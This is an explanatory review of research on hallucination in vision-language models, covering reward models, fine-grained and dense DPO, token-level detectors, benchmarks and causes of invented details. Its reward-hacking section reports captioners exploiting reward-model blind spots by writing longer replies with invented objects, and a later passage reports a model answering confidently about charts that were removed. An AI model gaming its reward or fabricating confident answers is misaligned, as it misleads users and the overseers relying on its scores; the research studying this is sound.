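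In training, the model processes the image, the instruction and a finished description in a single pass. At the last token of each sentence, the classification head predicts the sentence's label. Training raises the probability of the label derived from the raters' marks and ignores predictions at all other tokens. The last token is a sensible choice because the model has by then processed the whole sentence.

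Each sentence needed a single label, so one inaccurate phrase made the whole sentence "inaccurate", and "unsure" counted as "inaccurate" too. The researchers also trained a version of the reward model that predicts a label at the end of each segment raters had marked. Both versions had a two-class form, which merges "analysis" with "accurate", and a three-class form, which keeps them separate.

| Unit judged | Accuracy, two classes | Accuracy, three classes |
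|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 79.2% | 71.4% |
| Segment | 83.9% | 77.2% |

Segments are easier to classify than sentences because a long sentence with one wrong word mixes good and bad evidence. However, the segment model needs the end of each segment to be marked, and new descriptions have no such marks, so it could be tested but not used to choose between descriptions. The three-class scores are lower mainly because there are more ways to be wrong. When Gunjal and colleagues merged the three-class sentence model's "accurate" and "analysis" predictions afterwards, it did about as well as the two-class model.

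The two-class version favors subjective commentary because it counts commentary as accurate and the researchers score a description by averaging over its sentences. What they average is the logarithm of the probability that each sentence is not a hallucination. For example, a description with two sentences, at probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, scores (−0.11 − 0.69) / 2 = −0.40. A two-class model might rate "Overall, the scene is peaceful" at 0.98, and adding that sentence would raise the score to −0.27 without making the description more truthful. A three-class model can at least distinguish commentary from observation, and Gunjal and colleagues used that version from then on.

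### Choosing the best of 64

The researchers used the reward model to score many InstructBLIP descriptions for each of 50 COCO photos that were not in M-HalDetect, and people labelled the selected descriptions by the same rules as before. Excluding analysis, 71% of the words in InstructBLIP's ordinary output were truthful. This rose to 82% for the highest-scoring of 16 descriptions and 87% for the highest-scoring of 64. The lowest-scoring of 64 was only 53% truthful, so the reward model's scores separated good descriptions from bad ones across a wide range.

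The reward model also worked on models whose descriptions were not in its training data. Using it to pick the best of 16 descriptions raised mPLUG-OWL's accuracy from 48% to 71% and LLaVA's from 81% to 83%. For mPLUG-OWL this is a 44% reduction in errors, although Gunjal and colleagues give 57% in their abstract. LLaVA had less room to improve, perhaps because its developers had trained it specifically on detailed descriptions.

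Fifty photos is a small test, but human evaluation was a good decision. Other groups were using GPT-4 to rate descriptions, but its public interface did not yet accept images, so it had to rely on captions and lists of object positions. Gunjal and colleagues examined its ratings and found that it missed hallucinations and penalised correct text.

### Direct preference optimisation

Generating 64 descriptions and keeping one takes about 64 times as much computation as generating one. It would be better to train the captioner to write a good description on the first try. A common method is to collect people's choices between pairs of outputs, train a reward model on them, and then adjust the captioner by reinforcement learning until it scores well. LLaVA-RLHF and RLHF-V, two other 2023 projects, trained captioners on raters' comparisons and corrections. Direct preference optimisation (DPO),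 which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues published that year, does the same job without a separate reward model.

Let x be the input, y an output, π the model in training and π_ref a frozen copy from before training. The goal is a high reward R(x, y) without straying too far from the original model. Training should therefore maximise the average, over outputs y that π produces, of

R(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

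The positive number β sets the price of straying. The model that maximises this average is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, the best model takes the original probabilities and multiplies up the outputs with high rewards. To check that it is the best, solve the formula for the reward:

R(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

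Substituting this into the goal leaves β log Z(x) minus β times the average of log[π(y | x) / π*(y | x)]. That average is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*.

The formula for R is the useful part, because it expresses a reward entirely in terms of a model's probabilities, apart from Z(x). DPO then adopts a standard assumption about choices: a person prefers output y_w to output y_l with probability σ(R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. Both outputs answer the same input, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and it cancels in the subtraction. The loss, which training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the choice that the person actually made:

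L = −log σ(β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]).

Minimising L makes the preferred output more likely, relative to the original model, than the rejected one.

### Training on single phrases

M-HalDetect has no preferred and rejected pairs, only labelled segments. Gunjal and colleagues therefore kept DPO's log ratio and dropped the comparison. In their fine-grained DPO, y is one segment and x is everything before it, including the image and the description so far. With

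r = log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

the loss is −log σ(βr) for a good segment and −log σ(−βr) for a bad one. The loss ignores every other segment.

Suppose r = 0.4, meaning the model now gives the segment about 1.5 times its original probability. The researchers set β to 0.5, so βr = 0.2. If the segment is "a brown dog", the loss is −log σ(0.2) = −log 0.55 ≈ 0.60. If it is "a cat sits beside it", the loss is −log σ(−0.2) = −log 0.45 ≈ 0.80. Before training, r is 0 and both losses are 0.69. Making the dog segment more likely has therefore reduced the loss, but making the cat segment more likely has increased it, so training will push the cat segment's probability back down.

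Fine-grained DPO pushes against the wrong phrases in a description, while ordinary DPO pushes against the whole rejected description, including its correct phrases. But the fine-grained version no longer follows from DPO's derivation, because Z(x) doesn't cancel when there is only a single segment. The formula in effect treats Z(x) as 1. The method also doesn't give the model a better phrase to replace the bad one. The case for using it therefore rests on experimental results.

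Gunjal and colleagues trained InstructBLIP's QFormer and output layer in two ways, once ignoring phrases marked as analysis and once treating them as bad. They tested both at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token, and at temperature 1, where it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities.

| Method | Truthful content |
|---|---|
| InstructBLIP, temperature 0 | 71% |
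| Best of 16 | 82% |
| Best of 64 | 87% |
| Fine-grained DPO, analysis ignored, temperature 0 | 83% |
| Fine-grained DPO, analysis ignored, temperature 1 | 75% |
| Fine-grained DPO, analysis penalised, temperature 0 | 70% |
| Fine-grained DPO, analysis penalised, temperature 1 | 58% |

Ignoring analysis cut the share of false content from 29% to 17%, about as much as choosing the best of 16, without generating extra descriptions. Penalising analysis removed the whole gain, which casts doubt on reducing over-specific claims by marking them as errors. The researchers suspect this happened because InstructBLIP often ended a description with a subjective sentence. Training against that sentence also made the model less likely to stop, so it may have carried on after running out of accurate things to mention. If they are right, the problem lies with this way of penalising commentary in this model.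 They did not test a penalty on over-specific facts alone, and their labels would not have made that possible.

They also noticed that the trained model's descriptions were slightly more generic than before and may have lost precision. Their measure could not detect this. It divides by the number of words, so a model can't score well by writing nothing, but a vague description such as "an animal on some furniture" still counts as 100% truthful. The accurate captions that van Miltenburg and Elliott found in 2017 were also too generic.

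### A verdict for every token

M-HalDetect's best classifier needed people to mark where each segment began and ended. *TLDR* (Fu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by scoring each token separately. Its Token-Level Detective Reward model applies one small linear layer at each token of a description and outputs the probability that the token is good. A description counts as good only if all its tokens do.

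Labelling enough tokens by hand would have been very expensive, so Fu and colleagues planted errors in captions, as FOIL had done in 2017. They started with more than 100,000 detailed captions, some written by people and some assembled by a language model from people's answers to questions about photos. A language model that couldn't see the photos then made eight kinds of small changes, such as changing a colour, count, position or the text on a sign. This produced about 658,000 altered captions, in which the words that differed from the original were labelled as bad tokens.

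| Model | Tokens judged correctly | Whole descriptions judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| TLDR, built on PaliGemma-3B | 98.6% | 83.1% |
| Same model with one score per description | – | 81.1% |
| TLDR, built on Llama-3.2-11B | 98.9% | 88.2% |
| Same model with one score per description | – | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o, by prompting | 95.5% | 52.9% |

More than 95% of tokens are good, so a model that approved every token would score about as well in the token column. Average precision on the bad tokens, a stricter measure, was 41% for the smaller TLDR model and 46% for the larger. On whole descriptions, token labels improved the score by only about two points. They helped with misnamed objects (91%, against 73% for the one-score model) but hurt with spatial relations (60% against 74%). Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is the rule that counts the whole description as bad if any single token is bad.

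TLDR's main advantage is that it locates the error. Fu and colleagues had GPT-4V describe 800 photos, and TLDR flagged 25 of the descriptions. When GPT-4V was given the flagged words and asked to correct its text, it changed 21 descriptions, and human judges found 12 better, 7 no different and 2 worse. When it was only asked to correct its text, it changed 15, of which 2 were better and 2 worse. Three annotators also corrected captions faster with TLDR, averaging 32.8 seconds per caption when it had highlighted the suspect words and 110.7 seconds when they knew only that something was wrong. The researchers did not compare the quality of these corrections, so some of the time saved may have come from reading the rest of the caption less closely. In a separate check of descriptions by three captioners, TLDR's sentence-level rate of missed errors was about 9% to 10%.

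Training TLDR also changed the underlying captioner. When the researchers restored the original output layer and applied a quarter of the learned adjustment, the share of PaliGemma's descriptions flagged for an error fell from 17.5% to 4.0%. But TLDR itself did the flagging, so this is weak evidence that the model made fewer errors. Applying the full adjustment badly damaged the model's ability to count.

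TLDR's training data is worse than M-HalDetect for learning to detect over-specific claims. The instructions for planting errors call for changes that are "very visually different", so the planted errors are conflicting claims by design. Every token of an original caption is labeled as good, so if the caption's writer guessed that a woman was someone's manager, TLDR learned to treat the guess as correct.

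### HalLoc: planting the errors that models make

*HalLoc* (2025) uses errors that vision-language models are prone to make, since planted errors are only useful if they resemble real ones. If a photo shows a glass window and a wooden shelf, for example, the false detail might be a glass shelf. Other errors come from things that often occur together, or from wrong answers that real models gave. GPT-4 then worked the errors into existing texts. The dataset has 155,953 samples, of which 39,237 are captions. On average, a caption has 58 words, fewer than 3 of them wrong.

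Human workers checked 300 samples and judged 91% of the planted errors to be false. The baseline detector is a small model that reads the text and the image and gives each word a probability for each of four error types. With the types pooled, it reached an F1 of 0.71 on captions. Flagging words by the probability that LLaVA gave them reached only 0.17. On objects, CHAIR scored 0.04 and the detector 0.68. Errors were much easier to detect in short answers and single sentences than in captions, where they are rare and scattered.

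*HalLoc* argues for probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts because some cases are unclear, and one of its experiments is directly relevant to over-specific claims. The researchers degraded the parts of each image that showed correctly described objects. As an object becomes harder to see, a supported claim about it should move towards "cannot tell". At the strongest setting, the average probability of hallucination rose only from 19.7% to 20.8%. Either the objects were still easy to see, or the detector hardly responds to how much evidence the image provides.

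### ZINA: real errors again, with human labels

In two later datasets, people again marked errors in real model output. For *onPanda* (2026), annotators corrected output token by token over 7,491 mostly Chinese sessions, recording where the first error fell and what should replace it. For *ZINA* (Wada, Matsuda and colleagues, 2025), 211 online workers marked wrong words in 6,854 English descriptions, averaging 174 words each, by 12 models, including GPT-4o. About 42% of the marked errors concerned objects, 31% attributes, 11% numbers, 9% relations, 5% named people or places, and 3% text in the image.

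The detector, also called ZINA, works in two steps. First, a model lists the suspect words and an error type for each, and a simple program inserts the tags into the text, because language models often garble a long text when they have to reproduce it with tags. Then a second model reviews each tag and suggests a correction. The detector's F1 for finding and classifying errors was 45, compared with 29 for GPT-4o, and it fell to 22 without the separate review step.

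An F1 of 45 is still low, and Wada and colleagues report that ZINA often misses errors. It also needs a detailed human-written description of the same image, so it can't be used on most new photos. The scores may depend largely on that description, since GPT-4o scored 27 without seeing the image, only two points less than with it. On *HalLoc*'s data, ZINA did better than the original detector on objects (0.82 against 0.68), attributes and scenes, but worse on relations (0.64 against 0.71).

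The 211 workers in *ZINA* had six error labels, and the instructions illustrate each with something the image shows to be wrong, such as an apple described as blue that isn't, or a sign that reads "GO" and not "STOP". If a description mentioned "a three-year-old rescue dog", a worker would have had to mark the age as an attribute error or a number error, or leave it unmarked, even though the image can't confirm it. M-HalDetect's raters could have used "analysis" or "unsure".

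## 2023 to 2026: raters compare and correct descriptions, and models are trained on the result

Marking every wrong phrase in a long description is slow and requires trained raters. Two other 2023 projects used raters differently. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023), raters chose the better of two answers. In *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), raters rewrote the wrong parts of an answer. By 2024, models were doing much of this labelling.

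### Choosing the better of two answers

Sun and colleagues paid online workers about $3,000 for 10,000 comparisons and used the comparisons to train a model called LLaVA-RLHF. Each worker saw an image, a conversation about it and two possible replies to the last question. The worker chose the reply with fewer hallucinations. If neither had fewer, the worker chose the more helpful or less incorrect one.

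The instructions defined hallucinations as inaccuracies "unsupported by the image content or real-world knowledge", which could include over-specific claims. The worked examples were more lenient. In one, a reply describes tourists and locals walking on a busy street, "possibly Hong Kong", and a man holding an umbrella. The explanation lists only the umbrella as an error, because nobody in the photo has one. A street photo rarely shows who is a tourist and who is a local, but workers who followed this example would have accepted that claim. Another example, about a sleeping cat, is contradictory as printed, because the explanation lists an error only in the first reply but the label marks that reply as having fewer hallucinations.

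Comparisons cost little to collect, but the raters often disagreed. In the conference version of their paper, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2024) reported that the raters' consistency was 69%, compared with 50% for guessing between two replies. The reward model trained on the raters' choices correctly predicted 65% of the choices held back for testing. This was close to the limit set by the raters' disagreement, so more training on the same kind of data might not have helped much.

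### Reward hacking

The reward model is a copy of LLaVA whose final layer outputs a single number for the whole reply. Training raises this number for replies that raters chose and lowers it for ones they rejected. Reinforcement learning then trains the captioner to write replies that score highly, with a penalty for diverging from the original model. DPO is based on the same objective.

Reward hacking occurs when a model's reward rises but people don't judge its output to be better. Suppose raters tend to prefer fuller descriptions, and the reward model often fails to detect when a described object isn't in the image. Adding "a cat sits beside the dog" would then raise the score even if there is no cat. Reinforcement learning tries many replies and reinforces those that score well, so it can exploit a weakness that rarely mattered in the raters' comparisons.

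In early experiments, Sun and colleagues found that the reward model sometimes missed the captioner's hallucinations, and that the captioner's replies became longer, which tended to introduce more errors. To address this, they gave the reward model facts about the image that the captioner did not have. These were the five human captions for COCO photos and, for some multiple-choice questions, explanations that people had written for the correct answer. In one illustration, the captioner can't read a restaurant sign clearly and guesses that it advertises American fast food. The human caption says that the restaurant sells Mexican food, so the reward model can give the guess a score of 0.

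The reward also included a bonus for correct answers to questions with a known answer and a penalty for length. For a detailed description, the penalty was 40 points multiplied by the number of tokens and divided by 896, so a 224-token description lost 10 points. For questions that called for complex reasoning, longer answers instead earned a small bonus.

Ordinary reinforcement learning with the larger reward model raised the score on LLaVA-Bench, where GPT-4 rates the general quality of a model's answers, from 86.3 to 93.4. The score on MMHal-Bench, which focuses on hallucination, stayed at 1.8 out of 6. With the added facts from the captions, the scores were 94.1 and 2.1. The captions may not account for all of this improvement, because this version also included the reward for correct answers.

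Captions help the reward model check only the claims they bear on. Five captions of the dog on the sofa would probably show that the cat was invented, but they wouldn't settle the dog's age. Captions can also contain guesses, like the boss and employee in Flickr30K, which could lead the reward model to favor descriptions that repeat them.

### MMHal-Bench

Sun and colleagues built MMHal-Bench from 96 images, each with one question. The questions fall into eight types of 12 each: attributes, absent objects, comparisons, counts, positions, surroundings, whole-image descriptions and miscellaneous tasks such as reading text. The researchers chose questions that an early LLaVA model answered with a hallucination. One example is whether the jam on a slice of bread is strawberry, when the bread has no jam.

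GPT-4 scored each answer from text alone, using a list of things in the image and a human-written answer. Answers without hallucinations received 3 to 6 points and those with hallucinations received 0 to 2, with more informative answers scoring higher within each range.

| Model | Average score | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, 7B | 1.55 | 76% |
| After fine-tuning on better data | 1.76 | 67% |
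| After reinforcement learning as well | 2.05 | 68% |
| LLaVA, 13B | 1.11 | 84% |
| After fine-tuning on better data | 2.43 | 55% |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 2.53 | 57% |

(7B and 13B are the sizes of the language models, in billions of learned weights.) Reinforcement learning raised the scores but did not reduce the share of answers with a hallucination. That share fell only during the earlier fine-tuning on human-written captions and on questions with human answers, so the later gain in score must have come from more informative answers. A model that declined to answer anything could get 3 points per question, more than any model in the table. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short or evasive answers can score well and recommend using LLaVA-Bench alongside MMHal-Bench.

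They also checked GPT-4's verdicts on two models and found that it agreed with people 94% of the time. But when Yu and colleagues used the benchmark for RLHF-V, they found that GPT-4 could not reliably detect hallucinations because the text annotations were incomplete, so they had people judge the answers. These raters found hallucinations in 65.6% of the larger LLaVA-RLHF model's answers, while GPT-4 found them in 57%. Later, in *RLAIF-V*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers. A human annotator agreed with 85 of 100 verdicts on MMHal-Bench and 96 of 100 on a new benchmark whose image descriptions averaged 706 words.

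Longer reference descriptions don't solve the problem of over-specific claims if the rating instructions allow such claims. The MMHal-Bench instructions encourage "detailed analysis or reasoning". In one of their examples, an answer concludes from a few people in the background that a beach is a popular spot for leisure. The only fault listed in the example's verdict is that the answer places a dog near water that isn't in the picture.

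### Correcting the wrong words

RLHF-V starts from an argument about what a comparison contains. Yu and colleagues write the difference between a preferred answer and a rejected one as

Y = Yₚ + Yₛ + Yₙ.

Yₚ is the difference people care about, such as one answer being more truthful. Yₛ is a shallow bias, a feature that correlates with preferred answers but doesn't affect their quality. Yₙ is noise from the many ways of wording the same thing.

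Suppose a rater prefers "A brown dog naps on a grey sofa" to "In this image, a dog is sleeping on a couch and a cat sits beside it" because the second description invents a cat (Yₚ). The opening "In this image" might also be more common in rejected answers (Yₛ), while "naps" and "sleeping" are different wordings of the same thing (Yₙ). The choice alone doesn't show which difference mattered. More comparisons would average out the noise but not the shallow bias, because the bias is consistent across the data.

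If the rater instead deletes "and a cat sits beside it" from the second answer, the original and corrected versions differ only in the error. Correcting an answer also spares the rater from choosing between answers with different flaws, and it gives the model a better answer to learn from. If both answers misread a clock, for example, choosing one doesn't teach the model the right time.

Raters corrected answers to about 1,400 prompts, most of which asked for descriptions or came from an existing training set. The answers came from Muffin, an open model from the same group. The corrected answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Objects accounted for 41.2% of the corrections, positions for 20.3%, numbers for 16.5%, attributes for 10.0%, actions for 5.3% and other matters for 6.8%.

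In principle, correction suits over-specific claims well. A rater who objects to "three-year-old" can delete it without deciding whether it is inaccurate or analysis, as M-HalDetect's raters had to. But the six categories describe what a claim is about, so they don't show how often raters removed a detail that the image could neither confirm nor rule out.

### Giving the corrected words more weight

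Ordinary DPO calculates the log-probability of an answer by adding up the log-probabilities of all its tokens. Most tokens in a corrected answer are unchanged, so Yu and colleagues gave the corrected ones more weight. Their version, dense DPO, replaces the usual sum with

log π(y | x) = (1 / N) × [S_unchanged + γ × S_corrected].

S_unchanged is the sum of the log-probabilities of the unchanged tokens, and S_corrected is the sum for the corrected tokens. The weight γ is 5. N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected tokens. Dividing by N keeps length from dominating the score.

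If a rater corrected 4 tokens in a 64-token answer and all tokens have equal weight, the corrected tokens make up 4/64, or 6%, of the total weight. If each corrected token has a weight of 5, the corrected tokens count as 20 and the others as 60, so the corrected share is 20/80, or 25%.

The weighting has a smaller practical effect than this suggests. The two versions of an answer are identical up to the first correction, so the words before it have the same probabilities in both and cancel out when the loss in ordinary DPO subtracts one version's score from the other's. The corrections therefore already dominate the comparison to some extent without the weighting. In the human evaluation, the weighting lowered the share of answers with a hallucination from 57.5% to 55.5%, a difference of three answers out of 146.

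### What people found in 146 answers

Yu and colleagues built this evaluation from 50 requests for detailed descriptions and the 96 questions of MMHal-Bench. Raters marked the hallucinated segments in each answer and recorded the type of each. The table shows the share of answers with at least one error of each type.

| Model | Object | Position | Number | Any hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
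| Muffin | 33.6% | 16.4% | 26.0% | 74.7% |
| Muffin, trained on VQAv2 only | 34.3% | 17.1% | 17.1% | 65.1% |
| RLHF-V with ordinary DPO | 21.9% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 57.5% |
| RLHF-V | 21.9% | 7.5% | 14.4% | 55.5% |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 37.7% | 17.8% | 18.5% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4V | 22.6% | 12.3% | 11.0% | 45.9% |

The abstract of *RLHF-V* reports that the method cut the hallucination rate by 34.8%. That figure covers only object errors, which fell from 33.6% to 21.9%. The share of answers with any hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, a reduction of 26%.

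The corrections produced only part of this improvement. Before using them, the researchers trained Muffin on VQAv2, a large collection of questions about photos with short human answers. This step alone lowered the overall rate to 65.1%, which was half of the total improvement. It did not reduce object errors, so the corrections probably account for the drop in those. The researchers also stopped randomly cropping the training images, because a crop can remove an object that the accompanying text mentions. With cropping, the overall rate was 59.6%.

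GPT-4V made object errors in about as many answers as RLHF-V, but its overall error rate was much lower because its errors were concentrated in fewer answers. GPT-4V also mentioned 2.1 times as many objects per answer, so RLHF-V's low object error rate is less impressive than it looks.

Yu and colleagues tried to match the detail of GPT-4V's descriptions by training RLHF-V on 1,200 of them. The model then mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, but the share of its answers containing a hallucination rose from 55.5% to 75.3%. They suspect the training taught the model to write details it could not detect in the image. Training on human-corrected answers carries less of this risk because they stay close to the model's own output.

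To test whether corrections are more efficient than comparisons, RLHF-V trained Muffin on 2,200 comparisons from LLaVA-RLHF instead of corrections. Training on 200 corrections reduced hallucinations about as much. But the corrections dealt with Muffin's own mistakes, while the comparisons dealt with LLaVA's, so the kind of feedback may not fully explain the difference in efficiency.

### Labels written by models

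It mattered a great deal which model had made the mistakes. *RLAIF-V*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, trained LLaVA-1.5 on the human corrections from RLHF-V. The model still invented an object in 28.5% of its descriptions on Object HalBench, a version of the CHAIR test that uses ChatGPT to find the objects in a description. When it instead learned from its own answers to the same prompts, with another model as the judge, the figure was 10.1%. None of the answers in the published RLHF-V dataset came from this version of LLaVA-1.5, and the models that supplied most of them tended to fail on different types of question.

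Collecting fresh human corrections for every new model would be expensive, so RLAIF-V uses a model to produce the labels. The procedure has five steps:

1. The captioner writes several answers to the same prompt. They differ only through random sampling, so their style is similar.
2. A language model splits each answer into claims and leaves out opinions.
3. It turns each claim into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is there a cat beside the dog?"
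4. The labelling model looks at the image and gives a probability for "yes" and for "no". It rejects the claim if "no" is more likely.
5. The answer with fewer rejected claims becomes the preferred one, and the captioner trains on the pair with DPO.

The researchers repeat this for four rounds, each time using new answers from the updated captioner. They remove some pairs so that preferred and rejected answers have nearly the same average length, which makes it harder for the captioner to improve its score just by writing less.

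Splitting the answers into claims made the largest difference. The table shows how often people accepted the labeller's choice, and how often LLaVA-1.5 described an object that wasn't in the image after training on the resulting pairs.

| Source of the labels | People accepted the choice | Descriptions with an invented object |
|---|---|---|
| 34B model, scoring whole answers | 66.7% | 53.1% |
| 34B model, claim by claim | 96.7% | 20.6% |
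| 12B model, claim by claim | 90.0% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4V, from an earlier dataset | 92.3% | 37.9% |

The acceptance rates are inflated by pairs in which people considered the two answers equally good. Still, the same labelling model did far better when it judged one claim at a time.

After the full training, human raters found a hallucination in 44.5% of LLaVA-1.5's answers to the 146 prompts, down from 67.1% and lower than the labelling model's 53.4%. In a second experiment, OmniLMM labelled its own answers, and its rate fell from 52.7% to 35.6%, below GPT-4V's 45.9%.

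LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate fell by 81% on Object HalBench but by only 34% in the human evaluation. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the human evaluation included short questions as well as descriptions. But they suggest that many of the remaining errors were not invented objects, the only kind of error Object HalBench counts.

### Checking each phrase as the model writes it

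Retraining a captioner takes a lot of computation. In *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) left the captioner unchanged and used a reward model to steer it as it generated text. They first had LLaVA-1.5 describe 500 COCO photos and split the descriptions into phrases. Hallucinated words were most common at the start of a phrase, where the model selects what to mention next.

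LLaVA-1.5 generated the reward model's training phrases by describing images under normal conditions, with noise added to the picture, and with a prompt that asked for plausible additions to the scene. It then checked its own phrases against the clean images, which provided about 400,000 accepted phrases and 40,000 rejected ones. The reward model is a version of CLIP, a fairly small model that scores how well a text matches an image, so it can check phrases much faster than LLaVA-1.5 can.

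When the captioner begins a phrase, the software tries up to five likely first tokens and uses the reward model to score the phrase that follows from each. It accepts a phrase that scores above a threshold. If none does, it takes the most promising one and makes the captioner favour words that depend more on the image, by comparing the captioner's predictions for the image with its predictions for a distorted copy.

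On AMBER, the share of object mentions that were invented fell from 7.8% to 3.9%, and the share of labelled objects that the descriptions covered fell from 51.0% to 48.2%. When the intervention started later in the phrase, 6.1% of object mentions were still invented. For a newer captioner, LLaVA-NeXT, invented mentions fell from 7.1% to 4.7%, but coverage fell from 55.8% to 45.3%, so much of the improvement may have come from saying less. At its strictest setting, the method also took about four times as long as a simpler way of steering the captioner.

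### Weighting errors by severity

Most of these methods treat all errors alike, although inventing a person is usually worse than getting the colour of a shirt wrong. In *Beyond Seeing*, Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026) tested a method that accounts for severity. They started with 8,386 pairs of answers from an earlier project, HSA-DPO, in which models had found the errors and rewritten the sentences. Each error had a severity of 1 (minor), 2 (moderate) or 3 (major).

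Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o mini checked whether the preferred answer in each pair was really better, and rejected 568 pairs. Adding two worked examples to the instructions raised the number of rejections to 1,254, so the verdicts depended heavily on the prompt. LLaVA-1.5 then tried to repair the preferred answers in the rejected pairs, and another model checked the repairs.

The training loss is

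L = −log σ(β × [Δ − λ × S]).

Δ, the same difference used in ordinary DPO, measures how much training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. S is the average severity of the errors in the rejected answer, divided by 3. Subtracting λS means that training requires a wider margin between the two answers when those errors are serious.

With Alqahtani and colleagues' settings (β = 0.1 and λ = 0.5), severity hardly matters. A major error (S = 1) lowers the term inside σ by only 0.05. At the start of training, this makes the push towards the preferred answer 2.5% stronger than in ordinary DPO, and for the same Δ it can never be more than about 5% stronger.

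The results fit this calculation. On Object HalBench, severity-aware training cut the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions with an invented object from 53.0% to 36.0%, but ordinary DPO on the unchecked pairs cut it to 37.7%. The severity-aware version with worked examples in the judges' instructions did worse, at 40.3%. On AMBER, ordinary DPO had a slightly lower rate of invented mentions than either severity-aware version. All the trained models covered fewer objects than the original, and none with a valid result beat its F1 on POPE's adversarial questions. Alqahtani and colleagues ran each version only once, so the small differences between them may be chance.

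### When the labelling model makes the same mistakes

A model can improve by judging its own answers because judging a single claim is easier than writing a description. For example, a captioner may mention a cat that isn't in the image, but correctly answer "no" when asked whether there is one. Self-labelling turns such cases into training data.

Comparing answers doesn't help when the model makes the same mistake in describing the image and in labelling the descriptions. Suppose it takes a folded blanket for a cat. If all its answers mention the cat, training on pairs of them can't correct the mistake. If only some do, the labeller accepts the cat and has no reason to prefer the answers without it. It might also wrongly reject one of those answers' correct mention of a lamp. It would then prefer the answer with the cat, and training would make the mistake more common.

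Human raters confirmed OmniLMM's improvement, but they still found hallucinations in 35.6% of its answers. These probably include many that the model could not detect. A model used as a labeller may also rate its own text too highly.

Zhang and colleagues checked 3,407 of LLaVA-1.5's verdicts on its own text against AMBER's automatic tool and found that 87.4% matched. The average doesn't show whether the other 430 or so were scattered errors or a few repeated ones. AMBER's tool checks objects against a list, so the test provides little evidence about verdicts on ages, occupations or relations. The reward model trained on LLaVA-1.5's verdicts correctly classified 72.0% of sentences in M-HalDetect, a dataset labelled by people. Gunjal and colleagues' reward model, trained on those human labels, had reached 79.2%. The two models differ in size and design, so the gap is only a rough indication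 of how much accuracy self-labelling loses.

Over-specific claims are a particular problem for yes-or-no labelling. If a captioner writes "three-year-old" because people often write that about dogs, a similar model asked whether the dog is three may give "yes" a slightly higher probability than "no". RLAIF-V would then accept the claim, even at 51% to 49%. The labeller can't give the correct answer, which is that the photo doesn't show the dog's age. Zhang and colleagues' prompt is stricter, since it allows "yes" only if every aspect of the phrase matches the image. But "no" still covers both claims that the image contradicts and claims that it can't confirm or rule out.

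Using judges from different companies could help, because their mistakes may differ. But Alqahtani and colleagues accepted a pair if either judge approved it, which gives up most of this advantage. If each judge wrongly approved 10% of bad pairs and their mistakes were independent, this rule would let through 19% of the bad pairs, while requiring both to approve would let through 1%. If the judges always made the same mistakes, both rules would let through 10%. Nobody independently checked the 8,062 pairs that passed, so the number of bad ones is unknown.

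## Why models describe what they cannot see: explanations from 2018 to 2026

A labelling model that shares the captioner's mistakes can't correct them, so it helps to know where the mistakes come from. Researchers have proposed five main explanations since 2018, and more than one can apply to the same error. Some are supported by interventions, in which researchers change the suspected cause and check whether the errors change, and others only by correlations between the suspected cause and the errors. Most of the tests count invented objects, so applying the explanations to over-specific claims is largely inference.

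### Language habits

The oldest explanation is that the model writes whatever usually follows the words so far. Rohrbach and colleagues examined it in 2018, in the study that introduced CHAIR. *HaloQuest* (Wang, Bingham and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has just written "keyboard" and may add a mouse that isn't there, because it has learned that keyboards appear with mice and monitors.

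Such habits would produce both conflicting and over-specific claims. People who write about a dog on a sofa often mention a cat or the dog's age. The photo contains evidence against the cat but nothing to rule out "three-year-old".

Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, measured how much each object word in a description depends on the photo. They started from this quantity:

I(image; next word | text so far) = H(next word | text so far) − H(next word | text so far, image).

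H is entropy, which measures how uncertain a prediction is. If adding the photo barely reduces the uncertainty, the text was already enough to produce the word. To estimate the prediction from text alone, the researchers kept the text fixed, swapped in other photos and averaged the results.

The version that worked best compared the word's logit with the original photo to its average logit with other photos. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. If "cat" has a logit of 5.1 with the dog photo and an average of 5.0 with the others, the dog photo contributed almost nothing to the word. Across three models from 2023 and two photo collections, this comparison separated real from invented objects with an average AUROC of 82%. Swapping the photo shows how much it affects the prediction, but the link between weak dependence on the photo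 and error is still a correlation.

### Descriptions without an image

A more drastic test is to remove the image altogether. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports that when all the charts were removed from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, OpenAI's earlier model o3 still gave confident answers about them 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. OpenAI suggests that training can cause this behaviour, because it may reward a reasoning model for answering confidently when it is unsure. The two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove that, but it does show that the behaviour is not inevitable.

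Asadi and colleagues included GPT-5 in their 2026 study, which found that leading models described missing images more than 60% of the time. Different test conditions probably explain the gap between that figure and OpenAI's 9%. OpenAI tested GPT-5 with step-by-step reasoning switched on, while some of the 2026 tests switched it off. The 2026 questions also covered much more than charts.

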